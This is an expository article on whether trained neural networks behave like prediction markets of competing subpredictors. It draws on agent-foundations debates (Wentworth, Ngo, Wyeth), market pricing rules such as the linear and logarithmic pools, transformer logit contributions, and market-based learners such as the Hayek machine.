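# Whether trained neural networks resemble markets of competing subpredictors

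## Prediction markets, neural networks and the proposed resemblance

In a prediction market, people buy and sell bets on uncertain events, and the prices of those bets serve as forecasts. A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to make forecasts. Some theorists of agency, who study what it takes for a system to form beliefs and pursue goals, have proposed that a capable mind works like a prediction market. In their proposal, a mind contains many small predictors that bet against each other. Predictors with good records gain influence, and the belief of the whole mind is the price at which the betting settles.

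The proposal rests mostly on mathematics and philosophical argument, but trained neural networks offer a way to check it against real systems. They predict well, and researchers can read and change every number inside them, which nobody can do with a brain.

### How a prediction market works

A contract in a prediction market might pay 1 dollar if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. If the contract trades at 0.60 dollars, someone who thinks rain is 70 percent likely expects it to return 0.70 dollars on average, a gain of 0.10 dollars for buying it. Someone who thinks rain is 50 percent likely expects to gain by selling. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until nobody with money left wants to move it further. Economists therefore interpret the price as the market's probability for the event.

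A trader's budget, or wealth, limits how far they can push the price. Suppose Ana and Ben start with 100 dollars each, and Ana buys 50 contracts from Ben at 0.60, paying 30 dollars. If it rains, Ben owes Ana 50 dollars, so Ana ends with 120 and Ben with 80. If it stays dry, Ana has 70 and Ben has 130. One day's result is mostly luck, but over many days money tends to move toward the traders with better information, provided they never stake so much that a single bad day ruins them. Those traders then have more influence on the price, without a supervisor having to decide whom to believe.

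Some traders make money without any opinion about the weather. If a contract on "rain" costs $0.60 and one on "no rain" costs $0.30, a trader can buy both for $0.90 and collect $1 whatever happens. Traders call this riskless profit arbitrage. Their buying raises the two prices until they sum to $1, which removes the inconsistency. Similarly, if "rain or snow" costs less than "rain" alone, a trader can profit without risk by buying the first and selling the second. A trader is therefore defined by how it bets at each price. The term "subpredictor" is narrower. It means a part of a larger system that makes its own forecast of whatever the system is forecasting, so an arbitrageur is a trader but not a subpredictor.

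Prices are exploitable when some trader can make unlimited gains against them at limited risk. A single bad price is not enough, but a persistent error can be. For example, if a contract that pays 1 when it rains is priced at 0.60 every morning in a town where it rains on 80 percent of days, a trader can stake a small fraction of their wealth on rain each morning. They can never lose more than they started with, and their gains grow without limit over the years.

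### How a neural network makes a forecast

A neural network turns an input, such as the beginning of a sentence, into numbers and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights or more. They are trained to predict the next token in a text, which is a word or piece of a word.

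The last layer gives every possible answer a raw score, or logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the logits are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of answer i is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

With three possible answers and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The usual measure of error in training, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.41 if the top-scoring answer was correct and about 2.41 if the lowest-scoring one was.

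During training, backpropagation computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and gradient descent then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. These steps repeat over an enormous number of examples. Neither step involves bets, budgets or prices, so any resemblance between a trained network and a market has to come from the mathematics of the forecasts or from structure that emerges during training.

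The loss gives neural networks and prediction markets a common measure. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, start from the fact that minimizing this loss is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of the probability that the network gives to its training data. They treat that logarithm as the implicit utility of the network and of any subagent inside it. Statisticians use the same logarithm to score human forecasters, because a forecaster scored this way does best, on average, by reporting an honest probability.

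### Why some theorists model agents as markets

The standard model of an agent gives it one utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Supporters of this model appeal to coherence theorems, which show, roughly, that a system either behaves as if it maximized some utility function or wastes resources. For example, an agent that pays a cent to swap A for B, another to swap B for C and a third to swap C for A ends up with A again and three cents less.

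In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth described a kind of system that seemed to fit neither of those two cases. His example was an agent that keeps pepperoni pizza when it has pepperoni and keeps mushroom pizza when it has mushroom. An indifferent agent would swap freely between them. Because this agent never trades in a circle, nobody can drain its money. Wentworth explained its behavior as that of a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and each can veto any trade that leaves it worse off. He argued that any set of preferences without cycles fits some such committee, with each member maximizing its own utility function.

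Markets were the main real example of a system that can be hard to exploit even though no single utility function over its total goods describes what it does. Suppose a market has two traders, one who mostly wants peppers and one who mostly wants mushrooms, and an outsider offers a large load of peppers in exchange for mushrooms. If the pepper lover holds nearly all the goods, the trade goes through. If the mushroom lover holds them, it may fail, even when the going price is the same. The distribution of wealth is therefore a hidden internal state. It results from past trades and affects later choices, but an observer who sees only prices and total goods will miss it.

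The argument covers only choices between outcomes that are certain, and Wentworth left the extension to uncertain beliefs as an open problem. It also concerns only behavior, and a system can choose as a committee would without containing one. Wentworth did bet, however, that a full scan of a human brain would reveal several negotiating optimizers rather than a single one.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell later argued against the original conclusion. They argued that subagents that can sign contracts in advance, with some randomness to keep the terms fair, gain by filling in the group's missing preferences until the group acts on a single utility function. Their argument assumes that the subagents agree about which trades are likely to come along. They left open the case of differing beliefs, where bets and insurance become possible.

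In March 2025, Richard Ngo, a researcher who had left OpenAI to work independently, published a version of the idea that centers on differing beliefs, under the name of coalitional agency. Ngo models an agent as a set of subagents that cooperate and compete. Each is a fairly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals, and can be divided into smaller subagents. When subagents make conflicting predictions, the usual approach is to average them, giving more weight to the confident ones, and to assign credit in proportion to confidence. Ngo objects that subagents can then gain by guessing what the others will report and adjusting their own reports. A prediction market weakens that incentive, because a trader profits by buying what it thinks is underpriced and selling what it thinks is overpriced. The market also lets subagents specialize and rewards them for finding and removing contradictions,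 as in logical induction, a mathematical theory of pricing logical statements so that no trader with reasonable computing time can exploit the prices. Ngo also proposes that the agent choose its actions by auction and settle its values by voting, but only the market for beliefs bears directly on networks that forecast.

Ngo described the work as vague and tentative. It is mostly an argument about good design. It gives a reason to expect markets inside real minds only if the process that shapes a mind, such as evolution or gradient descent, has to deal with parts that would otherwise manipulate the average. It is far from obvious that the parts of a neural network can do anything like this.

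### The dispute over trained networks

Ngo had discussed these ideas at *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU*, a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in early March 2025. Cole Wyeth, another researcher in the field, disagreed and, at Ngo's request, wrote up the disagreement in a comment on Ngo's earlier essay, *Why I’m not a Bayesian* (2024). The essay argues against treating beliefs simply as probabilities attached to statements that are either true or false.

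Wyeth understood Ngo to be claiming that agents are coalitions of subagents, that they must be coalitions to solve hard problems, and that AIXI is therefore irrelevant to understanding agency. AIXI is a theoretical ideal agent, impossible to run in full, that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Wyeth responded by pointing to working programs that have no real subagents. A basic chess engine searches through moves and scores positions by a fixed rule. A simplified version of AIXI, with one set of beliefs and one reward signal, learns a wide variety of games from scratch.

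Wyeth also noted that the small parts of a system might have some low-level agency and still add up to a conventional agent. A Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of specialized organisms, yet it behaves so much like one animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish. For Ngo's coalitional model to be useful, Wyeth argued, the subagents must be large enough, relative to the whole, to negotiate with one another in pursuit of distinct objectives, and their compromise must determine what the system does.

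Wyeth then appealed to machine learning, writing that the best-performing algorithms "don't look very coalitional". Mixtures of experts, which send each input to a few of many parallel subnetworks, did not seem worthwhile to Wyeth, though their wide use in large language models contradicts this judgment. Wyeth added that the top game-playing systems were not ten separate agents combined. Random forests, which pool the outputs of many small decision trees, work well on some problems, but Wyeth thought the trees were too weak to count as subagents and were closer to single neurons.

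Ngo answered most of the comment but left this part and the examples from biology alone, saying that their intuitions were "a bit too different to usefully resolve via text". Ngo agreed that one could describe the simple units at the bottom of the hierarchy as maximizing a utility function of narrow scope, such as one for picking up a cup within the next second, but argued that above that level an agent has to combine parts that do not share concepts. One part may produce a clever plan that another cannot criticize on the plan's own terms, even though the second part's rules of thumb predict that it will fail. A chess program can ignore such warnings because it calculates so many lines so exactly. Ngo expected AIXI-like and coalitional agents to converge at the limit of perfect planning, but expected the coalitional description to work better for every realistic agent short of that limit,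 including some far more capable than people.

About two months later, Wyeth reported a partial change of mind. Wyeth remained unconvinced by coalitional agency but had grown more convinced that Bayesianism, the view that a reasoner should hold probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule, is not a complete theory of intelligence. Wyeth's objection was that Bayesianism assumes the truth is among the hypotheses under consideration, which may never hold for an agent that is part of the world it is modeling. Wyeth now saw Bayesian learning as one of several methods for combining expert advice, and saw merit in methods whose experts make predictions on only some questions, with logical induction as the extreme case.

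That is a real move toward the market picture of belief, but it came from theory rather than from neural networks, and the argument about networks never took place. Wyeth's examples would not have settled that argument, because they concern the outer design of a system. The fact that engineers do not join agents together is little evidence of what gradient descent builds inside one network. Conversely, a network with components labeled "experts" may contain nothing that makes its own forecast.

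### Four tests for a market inside a network

Resemblance is a loose idea, and almost any system with parts resembles a market somewhat. Four tests make the claim definite enough to check.

1. The forecast test: the parts make forecasts of the same target, and an observer can read each forecast separately.
2. The budget test: each part has a budget that grows with its predictive success and limits its influence on the result.
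3. The price test: a price-like quantity combines the forecasts and feeds back to the parts, which respond to it.
4. The exploitation test: the combined forecasts resist traders who look for unlimited gains at limited risk.

The forecast test is easy to pass by algebra alone. Lee and colleagues prove that any probability distribution that gives every outcome some chance can be split into any number of distinct component distributions. These recombine by a logarithmic pool, a weighted geometric average rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose a network gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we invent a subpredictor that gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. We can then calculate a second subpredictor, with probabilities of about 0.19, 0.56 and 0.25, so that multiplying the two forecasts for each answer, taking square roots and rescaling gives the network's own probabilities. Almost any other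 choice for the first subpredictor would also have worked. Lee and colleagues do not require the component distributions to match any circuit in the network, meaning a set of its parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. They also take the pooling weights as given, with no rule that raises a weight after a good forecast. Passing the forecast test counts as evidence only if the forecasts come from parts that someone has located in the network.

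An ordinary weighted average is the natural alternative to a market, and it also passes some of these tests. If Ana puts the chance of rain at 0.8 and Ben puts it at 0.4, their equally weighted average is 0.6. This average passes the forecast test because each forecast exists before anyone combines them. It fails the budget test because Ana's weight stays at one half even after a hundred wet days in a row. It only partly passes the price test, because the figure of 0.6 combines the two opinions, but Ana and Ben could have submitted their forecasts without ever learning the result.

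The exploitation test also gives different results at a single moment and over time. At any one moment, the average is safe from arbitrage as long as its members are. If Ana's probabilities for rain and no rain sum to 1, and Ben's do too, so do the averages. Over time, however, a trader can exploit the average. In the town where it rains on 80 percent of days, the trader can buy at 0.60 every morning because the price never adjusts. It is therefore only weak evidence for a market if a network's probabilities are consistent with one another at a single moment. It would be stronger evidence if they stayed hard to exploit over a long run of questions.

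An average that updates its weights by Bayes' rule closes much of this gap. After each day, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. One wet day moves Ana's weight from one half to two thirds, and the next forecast rises to about 0.67. The weights behave like budgets, and over time the average becomes hard to exploit if at least one forecaster predicts well. Ana and Ben still never respond to the combined forecast, so this average fails the feedback half of the price test. For some betting rules, though, a market and this average produce exactly the same forecasts, and in those cases no record of a network's forecasts, however long, could show which of the two it contains.

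## Theory: market prices as ways of combining predictions

The price in a prediction market depends on both what the traders believe and how they bet. Economists describe a trader's betting with a utility function, which gives the value the trader places on each level of wealth. *Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, 2011) calculates the prices that result from several utility functions. Two of these prices are standard averages of the traders' beliefs, known as the linear pool and the logarithmic pool. Neural networks combine numbers in closely related ways, so these results help identify which market a network could resemble.

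In Storkey's model, exactly one of several outcomes will occur, and the market offers a contract for each outcome, which pays 1 if that outcome occurs. Contract k has price c(k), and the prices sum to 1 because arbitrage would otherwise be possible. Trader i has wealth Wᵢ, gives outcome k the probability pᵢ(k), and holds sᵢ(k) contracts on it, where a negative number means a sale. Each trader takes the prices as given and chooses the holdings with the highest expected utility. The market is in equilibrium when the traders' holdings of each contract sum to zero.

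A trader who buys one contract on every outcome pays 1 and gets 1 back whichever outcome occurs. Such purchases don't affect the trader's final wealth, so we can add or remove them until the net cost of each trader's purchases and sales is zero. Trader i's final wealth is then Wᵢ + sᵢ(k) if outcome k occurs.

### Logarithmic utility and the linear pool

Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth is worth the same to a trader, and losing everything is infinitely bad. Maximizing the expected value of this utility gives the betting strategy called the Kelly rule, which makes wealth grow fastest in the long run.

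A trader who follows it maximizes the sum over outcomes of pᵢ(k) log(Wᵢ + sᵢ(k)). At the best choice, an extra dollar brings the same expected gain whichever contract it buys, since otherwise the trader would move money to the better one. A dollar buys 1/c(k) contracts, and each adds pᵢ(k) / (Wᵢ + sᵢ(k)) to expected utility. The ratio pᵢ(k) / [c(k)(Wᵢ + sᵢ(k))] must therefore be equal for all outcomes. Because the holdings cost nothing on balance, that common value is 1/Wᵢ, which gives

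Wᵢ + sᵢ(k) = Wᵢ pᵢ(k) / c(k).

Now add up this equation over all traders. The holdings cancel, the left side becomes the total wealth, and the price is

c(k) = (W₁p₁(k) + W₂p₂(k) + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …).

This is a linear pool of the traders' beliefs, with their wealth as the weights.

Suppose Ana has 60 dollars and puts the chance of rain at 0.8, while Ben has 40 dollars and puts it at 0.3. The price of a rain contract is (60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.60. At a price of 0.50, Ana would want to buy 72 contracts and Ben would want to sell only 32, so the price would rise. At 0.60, Ana wants to buy the same number that Ben wants to sell, 50, and she pays him 30 dollars for them. If it rains, Ben owes Ana 50 dollars, which leaves Ana with 80 and Ben with 20. If it stays dry, Ana has 30 and Ben has 70.

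*Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, Millin and Geras, 2012) gives an equivalent description in which each trader spends all their wealth, dividing it among the contracts in proportion to their beliefs. Ana puts 48 dollars on rain and 12 on no rain, and Ben puts 12 on rain and 28 on no rain. Rain attracts 60 of the 100 dollars, so its price is 0.60. Ana would divide her money the same way at any price, so she could place her bets before the market opened. This market therefore has no feedback from price to trader, which is half of the price test, and that is why its forecasts can exactly match those of a plain average.

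Some designers of artificial markets gave their traders this spending rule without deriving it from a utility function. Hu (2012) points out in *Combinatorial Modelling and Learning with Prediction Markets* that the price is again the wealth-weighted mean, and that with equal wealth it has the same form as the output of a random forest. A random forest can thus be viewed as a market whose traders started with equal wealth and have not yet gained or lost any.

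### Wealth as a Bayesian prior

The equation for final wealth is also a learning rule. When outcome k occurs, each trader's wealth is multiplied by pᵢ(k) / c(k), the trader's probability for k divided by the market's. Bayes' rule updates a forecaster's weight in the same way, and dividing by the market price c(k) is the rescaling step.

In the example, "Ana is right" and "Ben is right" can be treated as rival hypotheses with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their shares of the wealth. The overall probability of rain is then 0.60, the market price. After rain, the probability that Ana is right is 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.60 = 0.8, and the probability that Ben is right is 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.60 = 0.2. After a dry day, the probabilities are 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.40 = 0.3 for Ana and 0.4 × 0.7 / 0.40 = 0.7 for Ben. In both cases, the probabilities equal the traders' shares of the wealth after the bets. If neither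 trader changes their forecast, the next day's price is 0.70 after rain and 0.45 after a dry day.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) reports a simulation of this process with 100 traders. Each trader began with the same wealth and a fixed belief about the event's probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The price closely followed the observed frequency of the event, even though no trader's belief changed. In one run, the event occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and wealth became concentrated among traders whose beliefs were near two thirds. The distribution of wealth matched the posterior distribution that a Bayesian reasoner would have reached from the same observations.

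They also proved a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. Let L be the market's total loss over all rounds, with loss defined as for a neural network. Let Lᵢ be the total loss of trader i, and let wᵢ be that trader's starting share of the wealth. Then

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

The proof starts by multiplying the wealth updates together, which gives trader i a final share of wᵢ × exp(L − Lᵢ). No share can exceed 1, so L − Lᵢ cannot exceed ln(1/wᵢ). If 100 traders start with equal wealth, the market's total loss is at most about 4.6 above the best trader's, however long the market runs. Over 10,000 rounds, that averages less than 0.0005 per round.

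By the same calculation, a newcomer who copies one of the 100 traders, bets by the Kelly rule and is too small to move the price can multiply their money by at most 100. None of the strategies already in the market can therefore exploit its prices, but new strategies may. Suppose it rains at random on 55 percent of days, and Ana and Ben are the only traders. An equal mixture of their beliefs would be exactly right, but Ben's average loss is slightly lower than Ana's. Ben therefore ends up with nearly all the money, the price moves toward 0.3, and a newcomer who believes 0.55 can make unlimited gains. By a converse theorem, any inexploitable prices can be written as those of some market, but a market with few traders may be easy to exploit.

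Storkey and colleagues describe a way of settling bets that avoids this result. Traders spread their wealth over a whole set of past cases, collect all their winnings together, and then repeat the process. The repeated updates fit the best mixture of the traders' beliefs, so Ana and Ben would end up with equal wealth. The payout method therefore determines whether trading leads to the best single forecaster or the best combination of forecasters.

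The price can also feed back to the traders, who learn from it. A cautious trader might stake only a fraction λ of the full Kelly bet. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as making the full Kelly bet with a belief equal to λ times the trader's own probability plus 1 − λ times the market's. In a simulation with λ = 0.2, the price stayed volatile and depended more on recent outcomes than on old ones. A record of forecasts could contain such a pattern, although a forecaster with no traders inside could also favor recent evidence.

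### Exponential utility and the logarithmic pool

Storkey's second main case uses the utility function −exp(−x), where x is wealth. This function allows unlimited debt, but utility falls rapidly as debt grows, and it never rises above zero however rich a trader becomes. The utility of final wealth is −exp(−Wᵢ) × exp(−sᵢ(k)). The first factor is the same for every outcome and every choice of bets, so the trader's initial wealth Wᵢ does not affect which bets are best.

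As before, an extra dollar must bring the same expected gain on every contract, so pᵢ(k) exp(−sᵢ(k)) / c(k) is equal for all outcomes. Taking logarithms gives

sᵢ(k) = log pᵢ(k) − log c(k) + a constant.

When we add up the holdings of all N traders and set the total to zero, log c(k) turns out to be the average of the values log pᵢ(k), plus a constant. The price is therefore proportional to

(p₁(k) × p₂(k) × … × p_N(k))^(1/N),

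rescaled so that the prices sum to 1. This is a logarithmic pool with equal weights.

With equal wealth, Ana and Ben would reach a price of 0.55 in the first market. In the exponential market, the geometric means are √(0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.490 for rain and √(0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.374 for no rain, and rescaling them gives a price of about 0.567. We can get the same number by averaging logits. For a question with two answers, the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, which is about 1.39 for Ana and −0.85 for Ben. Their average is 0.27, which corresponds to a probability of 0.567. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, the logarithmic pool is an arithmetic mean on this scale.

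The two pools differ more when one forecaster is nearly certain. For forecasts of 0.001 and 0.5, an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the logarithmic pool is about 0.03 and the linear pool is about 0.25. It is less clear which pool is better in practice. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) compared the two for repeated forecasts by language models, and the logarithmic pool, which averages logits, did not consistently do better.

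The important difference for the budget test is that traders in the exponential market gain and lose wealth, but their wealth doesn't affect the price. Ana buys about 1.12 rain contracts from Ben whether she has 60 dollars or 60 million. Ben loses about 0.48 dollars to Ana each rainy day, and the next day's price is still 0.567. If he starts with 40 dollars, he is about 8 dollars in debt after a hundred rainy days, but he still has as much influence on the price as he did on the first day.

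A logarithmic pool can still have unequal weights. Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, tie the weights to the traders' attitudes to risk. A trader who tolerates more risk places larger bets and moves the price further. Hu and Storkey (2014), in *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning*, obtain a similar formula for a market where traders deal one at a time with a central market maker. *Equilibrium in risk-sharing games* (2014) also describes each trader completely by a risk tolerance and a set of beliefs. Risk tolerance is fixed in these models, so forecasting well does not increase it.

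Some markets lie between the two cases. Storkey and colleagues studied traders with isoelastic utility, for whom the share of wealth staked on each contract does not depend on how rich they are. A parameter η measures the traders' caution, and η = 1 gives logarithmic utility. The paper's equations imply that, as η grows, the price approaches a logarithmic pool weighted by wealth. A market can therefore come close to the logarithmic pool and still shift wealth toward better predictors, but the shift becomes slower as η grows because traders bet less. For Ana with 60 dollars and Ben with 40, η = 10 gives a price of about 0.62. If it rains, Ana's wealth rises only to about 62 dollars, compared with 80 under logarithmic utility.

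### Market makers and the softmax formula

The softmax formula is also a pricing rule for real prediction markets. Many of them use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises the price of whatever people buy. In the most common design, if traders have bought q(k) contracts on outcome k in total, the price is

c(k) = exp(q(k)/b) / (exp(q(1)/b) + exp(q(2)/b) + …),

where b sets how slowly prices move. If b is 100 and traders have bought 200, 100 and 0 contracts on three outcomes, the prices are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the same as a network's probabilities for logits of 2, 1 and 0. Each purchase adds to q, just as each part of a network adds to the logits.

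*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) connects such market makers to a classic problem in machine learning. A learner divides weight among N experts, observes each expert's loss in every round, and aims for a total loss close to the best expert's. Its regret is the difference between these two totals. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

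Chen and Vaughan turn a market maker into such a learner by treating each expert's loss as a sale of that expert's contract, which lowers the contract's price. The prices are the learner's degrees of trust in the experts. For losses between 0 and 1 over T rounds, the softmax market maker gives a regret of at most 2√(T ln N). With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 429 in total, or 0.043 per round. The result holds for a family of market makers whose losses are limited and whose prices change smoothly.

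In this translation, the experts correspond to the outcomes people bet on, the trades correspond to data, and the learner is the market maker. The pricing formula doesn't depend on who made a trade or how much money that trader has left, so the connection does not imply that a softmax contains subpredictors with budgets. In the guarantee for Kelly bettors, by contrast, the traders are the experts, and each trader's wealth is the learner's trust in that trader.

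### Which market a network resembles

An ensemble that averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks uses the same formula as the market with logarithmic utility, with the averaging weights in place of wealth. If the weights are equal and never change, the ensemble matches that market only on the market's first day. Updating the weights by Bayes' rule after each outcome makes the match exact, and the ensemble then passes the budget test.

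A single network's output has a different structure. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes it further. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the logits as a linear function of that total, so each part contributes separately to every logit. Lee and colleagues point out that adding logits in this way corresponds to logarithmic pooling.

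*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured these contributions in a language model that had been told not to use a particular word. When the model avoided the word, the feed-forward parts in the late layers contributed +9.7 to the word's logit and the attention parts −1.2. When it used the word anyway, the figures were +12.4 and −0.8. One could describe the feed-forward parts as buying the word and the attention parts as selling it. The forecast test can use these contributions because they come from identified parts of the network.

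A part's contribution does not by itself determine a forecast, though. Suppose a part adds 1 to the logit of rain relative to no rain. If we treat it as one of two equally weighted members of a logarithmic pool, its own forecast must be an 88 percent chance of rain. If we treat it as one of ten, its forecast must be 99.995 percent. The network's output is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the sum which forecast to attribute to the part.

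Storkey's model of niche traders removes this ambiguity. A niche trader has a view on only a few matters and otherwise accepts the market price. Its belief is proportional to c(k) × Fᵢ(k), where Fᵢ(k) is above 1 for outcomes that the trader considers underpriced. If one ordinary trader has belief p₀ and everyone has exponential utility, the price is proportional to

p₀(k) × F₁(k) × F₂(k) × …

There is no longer a power of 1/N, so the logarithms add up just as logits do. This market is the closest of these to a network's output layer, but it is barely a market, because a niche trader's wealth has no effect on its bets and it places the same order at every price, apart from bundles of all the contracts, which cancel out. A part that added a fixed number to each logit would do the same.

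The formula also fits a single reasoner that weighs evidence. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each way of combining two forecasts is correct. Averaging probabilities is correct when exactly one of the forecasts applies and we do not know which. Adding logits is correct when the forecasts start from even odds and rest on independent evidence. Two reports of 0.8 then combine to 0.94, because each adds evidence to the other. Niche traders can be interpreted the same way, with p₀ as the prior probability and each Fᵢ as the strength of one piece of evidence. Additive logits are therefore no more evidence for an internal market than for ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

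The resemblance is weakest on the budget test. In the softmax market, a trader who changes the probability of the actual outcome from p to p′ earns b × log(p′/p), which is b times the reduction in loss. One could keep the same accounts for a transformer by calculating the forecast after each layer and crediting the layer with any improvement. But the network has no such accounts, and a layer that would have earned a large profit has no more influence on the next forecast than its weights already give it. Training does change how strongly each part contributes, but through backpropagation rather than winnings.

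The result of the price test is less definite. Later layers read the residual stream, so they can respond to what earlier layers have added, much as a trader responds to the current price. But while the network produces a given token, an early layer cannot revise its contribution in response to later layers.

Normalization makes even the additive picture inexact. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size at several points. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) describes a design that does this before each attention and feed-forward layer, so both can still add their outputs directly to the stream. Language models usually rescale the stream once more before they calculate the logits, so *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) calls the step from the residual stream to the logits only approximately linear.

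Suppose one part of a network adds 3 in one direction, another adds 4 at a right angle to it, and normalization divides the total by its length. The length is 5, so the first part contributes 0.6 after rescaling. Without the second part, the length would be 3 and the first part would contribute 1. Researchers can hold the divisor at its measured value so that the contributions add up exactly for that input, but they can't then use the sum to predict what would happen if one part were missing.

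Normalization makes the parts compete for a limited total, somewhat as traders compete for a fixed amount of money. But a part's share depends on the size and direction of its output for the current input, not on what it predicted for earlier ones.

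## Learning by trading compared with learning by backpropagation

When a neural network makes a bad forecast, billions of weights have contributed to it, and a learning method has to determine which ones to change. Backpropagation does this by calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. A market does it with payments. Its parts earn money from whoever uses what they produce, and go broke if they produce nothing useful.

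Several groups have built programs that learn through payments, so we can compare this method with backpropagation in practice. Some theorists argue that the two methods are the same, because prices in a competitive market equal the derivatives that backpropagation computes.

### A learner that is a market

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, describe a general design for such a program, which they call a deep market. It suits tasks that take several steps and may bring a reward only at the end. Many small programs, or agents, compete for a single item, the right to act on the world and collect any reward. In each round, every agent observes the current situation and proposes an action and a bid.

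1. The market caps each bid at the agent's wealth.
2. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid to the previous winner, who owned the world until then.
3. The new owner carries out its action, which changes the world, and keeps any reward that results.
4. In the next round, it sells the changed world to the next winner.

Suppose a locked box holds a prize worth 10. One agent can unlock the box, another can open it, and each starts with 6. The unlocking agent wins the first round with a bid of 3 and gets no reward, because the box is still shut. The opening agent would bid 8 for an unlocked box but has only 6, so it pays the unlocking agent 6, opens the box and collects 10. The unlocking agent now has 9 and the opening agent has 10. On the next box, the opening agent can afford its full bid of 8, so the unlocking agent will make a profit of 5 instead of 3.

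The unlocking agent never collects the reward directly, but it earns money because unlocking makes the world more valuable to the next agent. If a second opening agent joins, competition pushes the bids toward 10, and more of the reward goes to the unlocking agent. At equilibrium, each agent bids what it expects to earn by acting, so the price at each step forecasts the remaining reward.

A deep market passes the budget test, because success raises an agent's wealth and wealth limits its bids. It passes the forecast test if we treat each bid as a forecast of future reward. It also passes the price test, although its price is the highest bid, whereas the price in the linear and logarithmic pools was an average of all the bids.

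The design goes back to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of 1985, in which money passes back along a line of agents like buckets at a fire. Eric Baum added strict property rights in the 1990s and named the result the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a version whose first agents are random computer code. An agent with more than ten times the starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy some money and takes about a tenth of its profits. An agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital disappears. A small tax on every instruction makes long computations expensive.

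The main test of the Hayek machine was to copy a stack of colored blocks by moving one block at a time, with a reward only for a finished copy. The machine learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods solved problems with at most eight blocks. One competitor, a neural network, solved four-block problems from the raw description and eight-block problems when it also received a count of the correctly placed blocks. Some of the Hayek runs used this count too. The result is evidence that trading can assign credit over long sequences. It is weaker evidence that trading does this better than backpropagation, because the neural networks of 2000 were tiny by current standards.

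The agents' success depended heavily on the rules of the economy. Baum and Durdanovic required that some agent own everything of value, that agents trade voluntarily and that every payment by one agent go to another. When they broke the last rule, the agents learned to exploit any way of creating money and stopped solving the problems. In another variant, they picked the winning bidder at random, with higher bids giving better odds, and the machine never solved problems with more than six blocks.

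Baum and Durdanovic use the same principles to explain why Holland's systems had disappointed. Many of Holland's agents acted at once and shared the reward, so an agent could profit just by being active when a payment arrived, even if it did harm. Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* calls the bucket brigade "a very poor approximation" and notes that everyone now uses gradient descent. A market inside an ordinary network would face the difficulty Baum and Durdanovic identified, because thousands of units act on the same input together and none of them owns the output.

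### Backpropagation as pricing

Wentworth (2018), in *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop*, makes the comparison in the other direction, starting from a market. His example is a supply chain in which one company turns natural gas into ethylene, a second turns the ethylene into plastic and a third molds the plastic into food containers. He argues that the prices along such a chain equal the derivatives that backpropagation computes.

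In a chain of two firms, the first turns x tons of gas into y = 3x tons of plastic, and the second turns y tons of plastic into z = y² boxes, which sell for 1 dollar each. With 2 tons of gas, the chain makes 6 tons of plastic and 36 boxes. The price of plastic should equal what a little more of it is worth to the box maker. The derivative of y² is 2y, so at y = 6, extra plastic yields 12 boxes per ton, and the price is 12 dollars a ton. Each extra ton of gas yields 3 tons of plastic, so the price of gas is 3 × 12 = 36 dollars a ton.

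Backpropagation does the same calculations in the same order. It starts at the output, finds that dz/dy = 2y = 12, and multiplies by dy/dx = 3 to get dz/dx = 36. At each step, it needs only the derivative it has just calculated and the rule for the current step. Similarly, the plastic maker needs to know only the price of plastic and its own production process, and can ignore the market for boxes.

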